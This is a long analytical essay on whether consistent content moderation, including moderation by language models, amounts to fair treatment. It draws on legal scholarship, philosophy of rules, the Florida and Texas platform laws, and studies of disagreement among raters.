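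A company might screen a million mask advertisements, 10,000 of them scams. On a strict setting, its software would block 9,000 scams and 20,000 honest advertisements. On a lenient one, it would block 6,000 scams and 3,000 honest advertisements. The company can apply either setting to every advertiser, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. It has to decide whether stopping another 3,000 scams justifies blocking another 17,000 honest advertisements. A company that uses a language model faces the same choice when it tells the model what to do in doubtful cases.

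Douek wants platforms to be much more open about their error rates and their reasons. She argues that most questions about speech rules have no right answer, and that public acceptance therefore depends heavily on how platforms make the rules.

In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek went further and called the "standard picture" of moderation misguided because it focused on individual posts. Kate Klonick, whose study of platforms' rules Douek had criticized, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that no such standard picture exists. Douek had based it on eight works, and Klonick shows that several of them already described moderation as a system of software, staff and outside influences. In her 2018 article, *The New Governors*, Klonick had written that the "vast majority" of moderation was automatic.

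Klonick argues that individual decisions are essential parts of any moderation system, so a systemic approach gives no reason to neglect them. She agrees that individual appeals often come too late and do little to change the whole system, but she worries that treating systemic and individual approaches as alternatives will endanger procedural protections that advocates fought to win. She also objects to Douek's proposal that a government agency oversee the quality of moderation, because it would give officials power over speech under a standard nobody has defined.

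The Arabic post supports Klonick's point about individual decisions. Meta corrected its Arabic slur list only after the Oversight Board took up that case. An average error rate for Arabic hate speech would probably not have shown which word was causing the errors.

### Different tests for easy and hard cases

In *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), Tao Huang of City University of Hong Kong objects that researchers judge content moderation by language models almost entirely on accuracy. Platforms restrict people's speech without a constitution or an election to authorise them, so he thinks researchers should judge the models by whether they make that power more legitimate, meaning easier to justify and accept.

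Huang judges decisions in easy cases, where the answer is clear, by their accuracy, speed and transparency. He counts the distribution of errors as part of accuracy. He would still worry about a system that decided 99.99% of cases correctly if its mistakes fell mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities.

A case can be hard because context is missing. In "William is such a Cheesehead", the last word may be a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team or an old slur against the Dutch. The rule may also be vague, or two rules may conflict, as they did when Facebook removed the napalm photograph. In other cases, the text of a rule may contradict its purpose or some higher principle. Huang gives the example of a comment calling another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board found that Facebook had followed its Community Standards in removing the comment, but overturned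 the decision because the removal violated the company's values and human rights law.

For hard cases, Huang replaces accuracy with justification and participation. The platform should give reasons that seriously address the facts, the rules and the user's concerns, and it should give the people affected notice and a chance to comment and appeal. He thinks the models are most promising for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users take part. He expected their slowness and cost to be drawbacks in easy cases, but that objection is much weaker now that Meta reportedly uses them on such a large scale.

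Separating easy cases from hard ones is difficult because a model that misreads a post may also fail to recognise it as hard. The Arabic post, for example, looks like an easy violation to a reviewer who notices only the listed slurs. It is also unclear whether explanations lead users to accept decisions. Huang cites a finding that users who received an explanation were less likely to have posts removed later, but they may have either accepted the decision or only learned what to avoid.

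### Consistency as a legal duty

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that illustrate what Tushnet fears. Florida's law requires large platforms to apply their standards on removing posts, banning users and secretly hiding content "in a consistent manner among its users on the platform". It does not define that phrase, and it lets users sue for up to $100,000 in statutory damages per claim. Texas forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from restricting people because of their viewpoint. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton*, the Texas law does not define "viewpoint" either.

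Florida's consistency clause lets a platform choose its own standards as long as it applies them evenly. In Texas, a platform that consistently removed every post praising a terrorist group could still break the law, because the policy itself singles out a viewpoint.

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, challenged both laws, and federal judges blocked them in 2021. The appeals courts then disagreed about whether the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, covers a platform's moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings because neither court had properly considered all the ways each law could apply. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* explains that the justices nevertheless treated platforms' choices about their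 main feeds as protected editorial judgement. A state may not override those choices to impose its own idea of ideological balance.

Neither case had produced a final judgment by the summer of 2026. On 18 June, Judge Robert Hinkle refused to decide the Florida case without a trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, *Order Denying Summary Judgment*, 2026). He found the consistency clause probably too vague to enforce against at least some platforms, because "consistency is often in the eye of the beholder". Other parts of the law require platforms to favour candidates and journalistic enterprises, which is itself inconsistent. Hinkle also thought a platform should not face severe penalties just because a jury later finds that one decision does not match another. The clause was still blocked in June, and *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins,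 2026) reported that a judge would try the case in September.

In November 2024 an appeals court sent the Texas case back to the trial court to gather more facts about how platforms moderate. The Clearinghouse still lists it as ongoing. NetChoice says the Supreme Court left the injunctions against both laws in place.

Florida argued that algorithms, not people, choose what users see. Hinkle answered that people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. He added that it would be "hard to label inconsistent" any decision made entirely by an algorithm programmed in advance. If so, automation would be the safest way to obey a law like Florida's, even if the program removed every post containing a listed word. A legal duty of consistency could therefore push platforms towards the crude rules that Tushnet warns against. But the problem with enforcing such a duty through large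 penalties does not show that a platform would be wrong to pursue consistency voluntarily.

### What supporters of uniform rules can answer

Supporters of uniform rules can reply that nobody can count errors without first deciding what an error is. Suppose a platform removes 100 contested posts, and one auditor thinks 10 of the removals were wrong while another thinks 25 were. If the two auditors check different groups of users, a gap between the groups' error rates may reflect only the auditors' opinions. Comparing error rates therefore requires applying one standard to all the posts.

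Huang comes close to making this point. He notes that researchers test models against human decisions as the "ground truth", and asks whose decision should count when people disagree. For this reason, he does not make accuracy the main test for hard cases. But the same disagreement also makes it difficult to say whether errors in those cases fall fairly on different groups.

The reply is sound, but it shows only that the audit needs a fixed standard. A company could have a few specialists judge a sample of posts very carefully while its ordinary reviewers remain somewhat inconsistent. The company can also find some faults without settling any contested question. Tushnet mentions filters that block people's real names because the names match English slurs, which nobody would defend.

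Telling someone whose post was wrongly removed that the platform decided 98% of cases correctly also does not restore her post or explain its removal. Douek has written that "[n]o legal system guarantees a right to an accurate decision", which is true, but courts do let people challenge the particular decision that harmed them. Klonick's view allows for such challenges better than a strictly statistical one, because it keeps individual complaints alongside audits of the whole system. A written policy that the platform applies to everyone gives the user a text to cite in her complaint, but this helps her only if the platform misapplied the policy, not if the policy required the removal.

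## Is consistent treatment fair treatment?

A platform can treat all its users equally badly, so defenders of uniform rules need an argument to get from "we treat every post the same way" to "we treat every user fairly". When they make this inference, they rely on the reassurance many people would feel if a policy required the removal of their post and the platform told them that everyone else who posted the same thing lost it too.

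### What makes two cases alike

The idea that we should treat like cases alike goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* finds it in the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, which defines justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". A judge whose will is constant applies the same rule to everyone it covers.

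In 1982 the American legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the principle that like cases should be treated alike has no content of its own. It must refer to people who are alike in morally relevant respects, since no two people are alike in every respect and any two are alike in some respect. But the principle doesn't specify which respects are relevant. Westen thought that once a rule specifies them, we can simply follow the rule, and that saying equality also requires the result adds nothing. He wanted lawyers to stop using the language of equality because he thought it confused them.

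If two posts contain the same slur but only one uses it as an insult, they are alike when only the word matters, but not when the speaker's purpose does. A platform that removes both posts and a platform that removes only the insult can each claim to treat like cases alike. If Westen is right, a company that makes this claim is saying only that it follows its policy, which may be good or bad.

*In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky 1983) replied that Westen had proved only that equality is insufficient by itself, which nobody doubted. Chemerinsky argued that we still need the principle because we have no other concept for recognizing that different treatment matters. The five reviews of the Arabic post support his view. Even someone with no opinion about reclaimed slurs can see that the platform owes an explanation when it leaves a post up one day and removes identical text the next.

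Another reply, in Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, is that rules are empty in the same way as equality. The US Constitution forbids laws that abridge "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether a state may punish people for hanging its governor in effigy. A court has to ask whether this is more like criticising the governor in a speech or more like hanging him. It can apply the rule only by comparing cases, so anyone who discards equality for being empty must also discard rules, whereas Burton would keep both.

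His argument fits the vaguer parts of a written policy well. A reviewer learns what counts as using a slur "in an empowering way" partly by comparing a post with others that clearly qualify or clearly do not, and these comparisons can improve a company's understanding of its own policy. A language model that receives the policy and one post at a time does not make these comparisons unless the company also gives it earlier decisions.

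### Why rules group unlike cases together

Frederick Schauer has a different objection to defending rules as fair. Every rule is a generalisation, so people who follow it must sometimes ignore differences that matter. His example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, although some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some adults are not. An official who follows the age limit as a rule must refuse even the responsible fifteen-year-olds, because making an exception for each of them would treat the limit as a rule of thumb.

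Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* makes the same point about precedent, the practice of following earlier court decisions. Two cases are rarely identical, so a court that follows a precedent usually chooses to disregard some differences between them. Schauer compares this to pass/fail grading, which gives an excellent student and one who barely passed the same mark. Schools may have good reasons to grade this way, even though the two students' work was not equally good.

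A platform that enforces a rule against certain words without exceptions treats an insult and a lesson about that insult the same way. If fairness means treating people according to the relevant differences between them, the rule is unfair to the teacher, however consistently the platform applies it.

Schauer still thinks rules are often worth having. His book *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) presents them mainly as a way of allocating power among decision-makers. Reviewing the book, DeCew (1994) reports that Schauer does not consider fairness or consistency a sufficient argument for rules. He thinks predictability also matters but is not sufficient either, since people can take rules seriously and still revise them. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, he calls the benefits of certainty and predictability "often overstated".

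Schauer gives more weight to the mistakes people make when they are free to depart from a rule. Suppose officials who always follow the rule make six mistakes in a thousand decisions, while officials who may set it aside make ten because they misjudge when to do so. He sees nothing immoral in preferring the first group, even though a wiser official could have avoided each of the six mistakes.

The argument about power does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Schauer imagines a police officer who sincerely believes that an unauthorised wiretap would do more good than harm. The officer may be right, but Schauer and many others would not want the police to have the authority to decide that. Similarly, a platform can argue that its policy team, rather than thousands of contractors, should decide what users may post.

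This is a reasonable argument for binding moderators to a written rule, and a company that replaces them with a model may get decisions that follow the rule even more closely. But the argument is about who should decide, so it gives users a reason to accept the results only if they also have a reason to accept the policy team's authority.

### Worse than others, or worse than one deserves

Suppose Amira and Ben each post a reclaimed slur that the policy permits, and the platform removes only Amira's post. Amira has lost something the policy entitled her to, and the platform has treated her worse than Ben. If it then removes Ben's post as well, it has treated them alike, but Amira's post is still down and Ben has also lost something the policy entitled him to.

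Philosophers separate these grievances by distinguishing comparative from non-comparative justice. *Distributive Justice* describes comparative fairness as giving everyone the same proportion of what they are due. Giving everyone only 10% of what they are due would satisfy comparative fairness, but full fairness requires giving everyone all of it.

A company that advertises its consistency is promising comparative fairness, which has some value because it rules out favouritism. But wrongly removing one person's post gives the company no reason to remove the next person's.

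A reviewer usually does not know which earlier decisions were wrong. Adam Perry proposes that the law should require a government official to follow another official's earlier decision in a like case, unless the later official is more likely to decide correctly. Suppose two equally reliable moderators disagree about identical posts. If each acts on her own view, they will make exactly one mistake and treat one user worse than the other. If the second follows the first, they will make either two mistakes or none, with equal probability. The expected number of mistakes is still one, but both users are treated alike.

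This is a good argument for consistency among reviewers of equal skill. Perry's exception limits it, because a specialist who understands the dialect is more likely to be right than a contractor who does not, and should not copy the contractor's decision just to be consistent.

Comparing cases matters most when nothing else can settle them. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) distinguishes the principle that like cases should be treated alike from reasoning by analogy and from the value of coherence, and looks for its distinctive role in cases where the available reasons do not determine the decision. Some contested posts are such cases. If a policy leaves open whether a comedian's joke about a religion should stay up, she is not owed either result. But she can object if the platform removes her joke and leaves up another comedian's equivalent one.

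Even then, a platform can treat people equally without giving everyone the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a coin toss is a fair way to decide which team starts a game, since neither team has a claim to go first. A platform that tossed a coin for each joke its policy left undecided would give comedians equal chances but unequal results. Defenders of uniform rules need to explain why equal results are better, and the most obvious reason is practical. When decisions are consistent, people can learn what a platform permits from the posts it leaves up, which they couldn't do if coin tosses decided which posts stayed.

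### Bias and noise in one equation

Even if consistency is not fairness in itself, it might make decisions more accurate, so that more people get what the policy entitles them to. The equation that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use in *Noise* shows when this happens:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between each judgement and the right answer. Bias is the average difference, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how far they spread around their own average. Each person's error is the group's bias plus that person's distance from the group's average. Those distances add up to zero, so the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared.

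Suppose a platform scores posts for severity from 0 to 10, and the right score for one post is 5. Five moderators give it 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their average is 5, so they have no bias as a group. Their squared errors are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4. A model that gives the post 7 every time has no noise, but its bias of 2 also produces a squared error of 4. Replacing the moderators with the model makes the scores perfectly consistent but leaves the average squared error unchanged.

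A model that always gave 6 would reduce the error to 1, but one that always gave 8 would more than double it, to 9. Removing noise makes judgements more accurate only if squared bias rises by less than squared noise falls.

Two methods with equal error on this measure can make different numbers of wrong decisions when a platform turns scores into removals. Suppose the platform removes everything that scores 6 or more. The post deserves 5 and should stay up, but two of the five moderators would remove it, and the model always would. Now suppose a worse post deserves 7, and moderators with the same spread around the right score give it 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. One in five would wrongly leave it up, while a model that scores everything two points too high would give it 9 and correctly remove it every time. Which method makes fewer wrong decisions therefore depends on how many posts deserve scores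 just below the cutoff and how many just above it.

The equation also works only if a right score exists. A company can audit noise without knowing that score, but it needs the score to measure bias. If informed people disagree about what a post deserves, the company may be able to prove that its new system is less noisy but not that it is no more biased. If it then reports only noise, which is easier to report, it may make a worse system look better.

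### The same errors, differently distributed

An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. In another invented example, 100 people write ten posts each, and all 1,000 posts should stay up. Moderators have an independent 20% chance of wrongly removing each post, so they remove about 200. A model that replaces them applies one rule to every post and removes 150, all written in one dialect by the same 15 people. The model makes fewer mistakes, but each of those 15 people loses all ten posts. Under the moderators, each person would lose two posts on average, and a given person's chance of losing all ten would be about 1 in 10 million.

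The consequences need not be proportional to the number of errors. Suppose the platform suspends anyone who loses at least five of the ten posts. With the moderators, each person has about a 3% chance of suspension, so about three of the 100 would be suspended. With the model, all 15 dialect speakers would be suspended. The company would have cut wrongful removals by a quarter but made wrongful suspensions more than four times as common.

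The other 85 people gain from the model and lose nothing. Someone who only added up benefits and harms might still prefer it if suspensions were rare and easy to reverse. But the dialect speakers can object that the platform has treated them worse so that everyone else could be treated better.

A defender of uniform rules can object that this model is inconsistent. None of the 1,000 posts breaks the policy, and the policy does not mention dialect, so it gives no reason to treat the posts differently. Yet the model gives 150 of them a different result. The objection is correct, and it shows that using one model for everyone does not guarantee the kind of consistency that matters. But the company would not find this fault by submitting the same post twice, because the model would give the same wrong answer both times.

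The example assumes, in the moderators' favor, that their mistakes are independent of one another and unrelated to dialect. Real moderators often share a background, a training course and a prejudice, and if most of them misread the dialect, its speakers would fare badly under the old system too. We should therefore compare the model's bias with whatever bias the moderators share, and only a test on real posts can show which is worse.

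### One mistake repeated everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman examined concentrated errors of this kind in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), mainly in hiring and lending. They start by arguing that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing staff foolishly. But applicants cannot demand that she pursue her own interests more efficiently, unless she has promised to use other criteria or her choice hides something like racial discrimination.

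They reject the argument that like cases should be treated alike for similar reasons. Two applicants are alike only with respect to some purpose, such as finding people who do the job well. If software accepts one and rejects the other, it serves the employer's purpose less well than it could, but they do not think this wrongs the rejected applicant.

The moral position changes when thousands of employers use the same software. Machine-learning systems can pick up accidental patterns in their training data. One image classifier told wolves from dogs largely by the presence of snow, because many of its wolf pictures were from winter. A hiring system might learn to reject graduates of a particular college because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees. If one employer uses that system, it does little harm because a rejected graduate can apply elsewhere, but if every employer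 uses it, she cannot find work anywhere.

Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary criterion cannot justify it, because it does not even serve the employer. An accurate criterion may not justify it either, since an employer's profit may not be a good enough reason to shut someone out of a whole job market. They therefore object more to the systematic exclusion than to the arbitrariness.

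Having a post removed is usually less serious than being unable to get a job, and Creel and Hellman say that their concern weakens as the good at stake becomes less important. On a large platform, though, one company's model already does the work of thousands of reviewers. If one moderator misread a dialect speaker's posts, she could once hope that the next would understand them. If a single model judges every post, she has to leave the platform to have her posts reviewed any other way.

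Moving to another platform may not help a writer whose post was wrongly removed if the other platforms use the same model. Suppose three platforms have separate systems that each wrongly remove a certain kind of post 10% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that all three remove the same post is 1 in 1,000. If they all switch to one model that is wrong 5% of the time and makes identical decisions everywhere, each platform halves its error rate, but the chance that the writer cannot publish the post on any of them rises to 1 in 20.

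Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman point out that different image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled pictures, often fail on the same photographs. Language models likewise learn from large, overlapping bodies of text. Platforms with quite different policies could therefore make the same errors if their models misinterpret a word in some dialect in the same way.

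Researchers call this dependence on one system "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model to show that firms choosing among the same candidates can make worse hires overall when they all rely on one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. When firms rank candidates independently, a good candidate underrated by one firm may still be noticed by another. The result concerns competition for a limited number of candidates, so it does not apply directly to posts, but a second, independent reading is valuable there too.

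### Should a platform add randomness?

Creel and Hellman object to the systematic pattern, so they propose breaking it up. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but give different results in individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. An employer could keep several such models and choose one at random for each applicant. No qualified applicant would then face the same mistake everywhere, and the employer would lose little or no accuracy.

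Predictive multiplicity is also common in moderation. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) found that retraining a model from a different random starting point could change the decision on about 30% of English statements. They compare such decisions to a judge flipping a coin. Like Creel and Hellman, they worry about a company picking one of many equally good models and enforcing its quirks on everyone, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Gomez and colleagues stress that the choice of model has no justification, while Creel and Hellman want to keep any one model from deciding every case.

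Using several models would help the dialect speakers in the earlier example only if the models made different mistakes. If one of five models misclassified posts in the dialect and the platform picked a model at random for each post, a person with ten posts would lose about two instead of all ten. If all five had learned the same error from the same text, she would still lose all ten.

Randomisation also causes problems for a platform that an employer does not face. Identical posts would sometimes get different results, which is the inconsistency the company promised to end. People could exploit this by reposting. If a threat has a 20% chance of getting past a randomly chosen model, somebody who posts it five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could prevent this by storing its first decision and applying it to every copy, but then an unlucky first draw would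 decide the result for everyone who later posted the same words.

There is also a moral difference between moderating posts and allocating scarce goods. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson defend partial lotteries for goods such as jobs, where more people have a claim than can receive one. A lottery respects the claims of those who lose, because somebody had to lose. On a platform, leaving up one harmless joke does not use up the space for another. If a post complies with the policy, its author is entitled to have it stay up, so giving her only a fair chance of that is not enough.

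When several equally accurate models disagree about a post, the post may need closer attention, and sending it to a specialist is better than choosing an answer at random. Specialist review costs more, but a company could limit the cost by reserving it for decisions with serious consequences. This approach will miss errors that all the models share. Readers whose mistakes come from different sources can help with those, and Tushnet's Verfassungsblog essay lists a diversity of moderators among the few things that help with borderline posts.

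### When a systematic error is easier to correct

Willner and Kahneman would answer that a company can find and correct a fixed bias more easily than scattered errors. In the 1,000-post example, an engineer who discovered the dialect problem could fix the model or the policy text and restore all 150 posts in an afternoon. The moderators' 200 mistakes have no common cause, so the company would have to find each one separately.

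The best reason to prefer a consistent error to a scattered one is that it is easier to find, but only if the company checks the posts it affects. Suppose one post in a thousand is in a dialect that the model misjudges. A random sample of 2,000 posts would include about two in that dialect, and getting both wrong would raise the measured error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Auditors who checked fifty posts in the dialect would quickly find the problem, but somebody must first suspect that the dialect matters.

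Creel and Hellman think this is often too much to expect. Auditors usually check groups they already know about, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly as auditors combine characteristics. Some methods ignore any group below a certain size to keep the calculation manageable. A model might misjudge people who belong to several small groups at once, or even a single person, without any standard audit detecting it.

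The auditors must also be able to recognise the error. If none of them understands the dialect, they may accept the model's mistaken label of abuse and record the removals as correct.

A bias stays constant only while the company keeps the same model. A company that replaces its model every few months may introduce new errors before it has finished studying the old ones, and it would have to repeat its tests on every group each time. Willner complained that moderators left before anyone could learn their biases, and replacing models quickly could create the same problem.

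Finally, someone with the power to make the correction must want to make it, and speakers of a minority dialect may be too few to affect a company's revenue or its average error rate.

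## Can people's judgements about content be made uniform?

If a company could get its reviewers to agree, by training them or improving the policy, it would not need a machine for consistency. Without that agreement, it would also struggle to build the machine, because it has to train or test the model against people's decisions.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure inter-rater agreement is to count how often two people who judge the same posts reach the same result. But this figure looks impressive whenever violations are rare. Suppose two raters each remove 10% of posts and agree on 90%. If they had picked posts at random at those rates, both would have removed a given post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have left it up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Luck alone would have made them agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

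kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these raters, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Out of 1,000 posts, each rater removes 100, but only 50 of those are the same posts, so the second rater would have left up half of what the first removed.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are, so comparing kappas from very different collections of posts can be misleading. If the raters each removed half of all posts and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.8.

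When there are more than two raters, researchers mainly use Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are related to kappa and interpreted in much the same way. On a common scale, values between 0.2 and 0.4 count as fair and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments and the conversations they appeared in, reports values from 0.2 to 0.6 for labels such as toxicity. Some of that disagreement may be about which comment in a thread is toxic, since raters can agree that a conversation turned nasty but blame different people.

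### Disputes among Reddit's moderators

On Reddit, volunteers moderate separate communities called subreddits, and some subreddits publish a log of every decision. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (*The Gray Area*, 2026) used these logs to study how moderators disagree. They collected 4.3 million approvals and removals, covering about 3.7 million comments, from 24 subreddits over five years. They counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions on it.

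Disputed comments accounted for 13.5% of the decisions. The paper's summary describes this as one in seven cases, but a dispute takes at least two decisions, so no more than about 8% of the comments can have been disputed. Many comments had only one moderator, and the study counts those as undisputed even though a second moderator might have decided differently. Neither percentage therefore shows how often two moderators would disagree if both reviewed every comment.

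Many disputes were corrections of crude software rather than differences of opinion. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, and in 93% of those the human restored a comment right after the bot had removed it. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics searched for "tren". Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of the disputed decisions belonged to cases with no bot, which is compatible with the 87% only if those cases involved far more decisions each.

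Moderators and bots had recorded usable reasons for 594,000 comments. Nearly 10% of the disputed cases concerned trolling, compared with 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (descending on another community to disrupt it) were also more common among disputed cases. Violations of formatting rules, such as overlong titles, were mostly undisputed. Moderators can see these directly but have to guess whether someone is trolling.

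When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experts were correcting less experienced moderators. They may be right, but senior moderators also have more authority, and they treat the last decision as correct in their study.

The researchers then gave six language models a subreddit's description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged comments that were real violations with the share of violations the model found. They averaged the scores for removals and approvals, so guessing would earn about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on cases where a human disagreed with a bot, and about 0.51 on disputes among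 humans.

This is weak evidence about what current models can do. Llama 70B is fairly small by 2026 standards, and even 0.61 is a poor score. Llama also scored about 0.51 on undisputed cases that involved a bot, so its low score on human disputes may not be due to the disagreement. Alipour and colleagues suspect that better models may not help, because the text of a disputed comment gives little evidence about the right decision. But the models saw each comment without the conversation around it, which a moderator could have read. The data also end in November 2022 and cover only subreddits that chose to publish their logs. Most of these subreddits dealt with political or controversial subjects.

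### Identity, politics and country

Earlier research had connected some disagreement to raters' backgrounds. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters who were not Black were more likely to call African American English toxic. *D3CODE* (2024), which collected judgements of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries, attributes the differences to moral values as well as culture.

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed how 16,221 Americans had judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Several people had rated each comment, which let Chen and Lee compare groups' judgements of the same text. Women wanted a comment removed 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted removal 39% of the time, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more often than White respondents. Gay, lesbian and bisexual respondents differed from others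 by only about two percentage points. Women did not rate the comments as more toxic than men did, so the two groups disagreed more about what to do with a comment than about how bad it was.

These averages differ only modestly. Whether a post is about the rater's own group can matter more. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, showed posts about eight groups, such as Muslims and women, to three members of the group discussed and three outsiders. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Two panels from the same group would also have disagreed on some of them, so identity explains only part of that figure. But outsiders tended to rate posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, and posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A reviewer from outside a group may therefore miss abuse of its members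 or remove posts that those members do not mind.

Members of a group often disagree about slurs that target them, so a platform might not get uniform judgements by letting them decide. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) found this disagreement when it asked people from the targeted communities to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Overall agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Agreement on whether a use was derogatory was somewhat higher, from 0.19 to 0.33. One reader took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

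Only 21 people took part. They had no training and no policy to apply, and they saw each post without its author's profile or the surrounding conversation. People who understand a friendly insult usually know who is speaking to whom. The study therefore shows that community members may misread such insults in a moderation queue that hides the context, not that they lack the skill to read them.

Political disagreement has a different pattern. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 3,357 Americans whether they would remove posts attacking various groups. Democrats and Republicans were both more willing to remove attacks on Black people and Jews than attacks on White people, and both became more willing as the language grew more severe. But in most categories Democrats chose to remove more of the posts, by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and they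 also removed more attacks on White people than Republicans did. An earlier study, *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, included eight headlines that both parties considered inaccurate. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want them removed.

In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post modelled on X's own example of a violation. The post called its targets "filthy animals" and said they should be punished. Only 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author. Another 21.1% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and 6.9% wanted the platform to do nothing. Support for removal or suspension was much lower in the United States than in France, Brazil and South Africa. In every country,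 people who put preventing harm before free speech were more likely to favour removal or suspension. Support differed little by whether the post attacked someone for their race, gender or sexual orientation.

Much of this political disagreement is about where to draw the line on a scale of severity that people largely share. A written policy can set that line, and reviewers can apply it even if they disagree with it. The policy is less helpful when a reviewer cannot tell what a post means.

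### Training people and tightening the text

A company that wants its reviewers to make the same decisions can train them, make its policy more precise, or combine several people's votes. Training alone often leaves much disagreement. The Facebook employees who agreed only about 40% of the time on what to report had a year's practice, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites research in which trained coders of political texts still disagreed systematically. Training can teach people one reading of a vague policy, but somebody still has to choose that reading.

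Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that anyone who collects labels should first decide what the labels are for. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views. Like survey results, these labels show which posts divide people and how many users would accept a decision. In prescriptive labelling, raters set their own views aside and apply a guideline. Disagreement then indicates that someone has misapplied the guideline or that it is unclear, and the company can fix either problem. A platform that wants to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues complain that many researchers have done neither properly, so their labels do not record a clear range of opinions or reflect a single standard.

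In one experiment, 60 people were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and all of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Pairs of raters in this group agreed 73.9% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group made the same judgement with only a short definition. They agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, apparently because the short definition left them relying on their own opinions.

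This is good evidence that a detailed text can lead people to similar decisions even when their own views differ. The research on identity and politics is weaker evidence about how people apply a policy, because most of its raters had no policy to apply and were giving their own opinions.

But Röttger and colleagues did not choose their posts for being contested, and at 93.7% agreement, two raters disagreed on about one post in sixteen. Contested posts are probably more common among those than in the full set. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites a 2017 study of German hate speech as an example of low agreement despite detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues accept that every guideline has gaps that raters have to fill with their own judgement, and that prejudice can affect how people apply even an explicit instruction.

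### Seeing a feature and finding a violation

Drafters often tighten a policy by replacing a broad judgement with a list of features to check. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a company can then work out violations by asking people whether the forbidden features are present, and found that it cannot.

The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts. Twenty people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone found at least one feature. Another twenty people read the code, decided whether the item broke it,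 and then identified the features that justified their decision.

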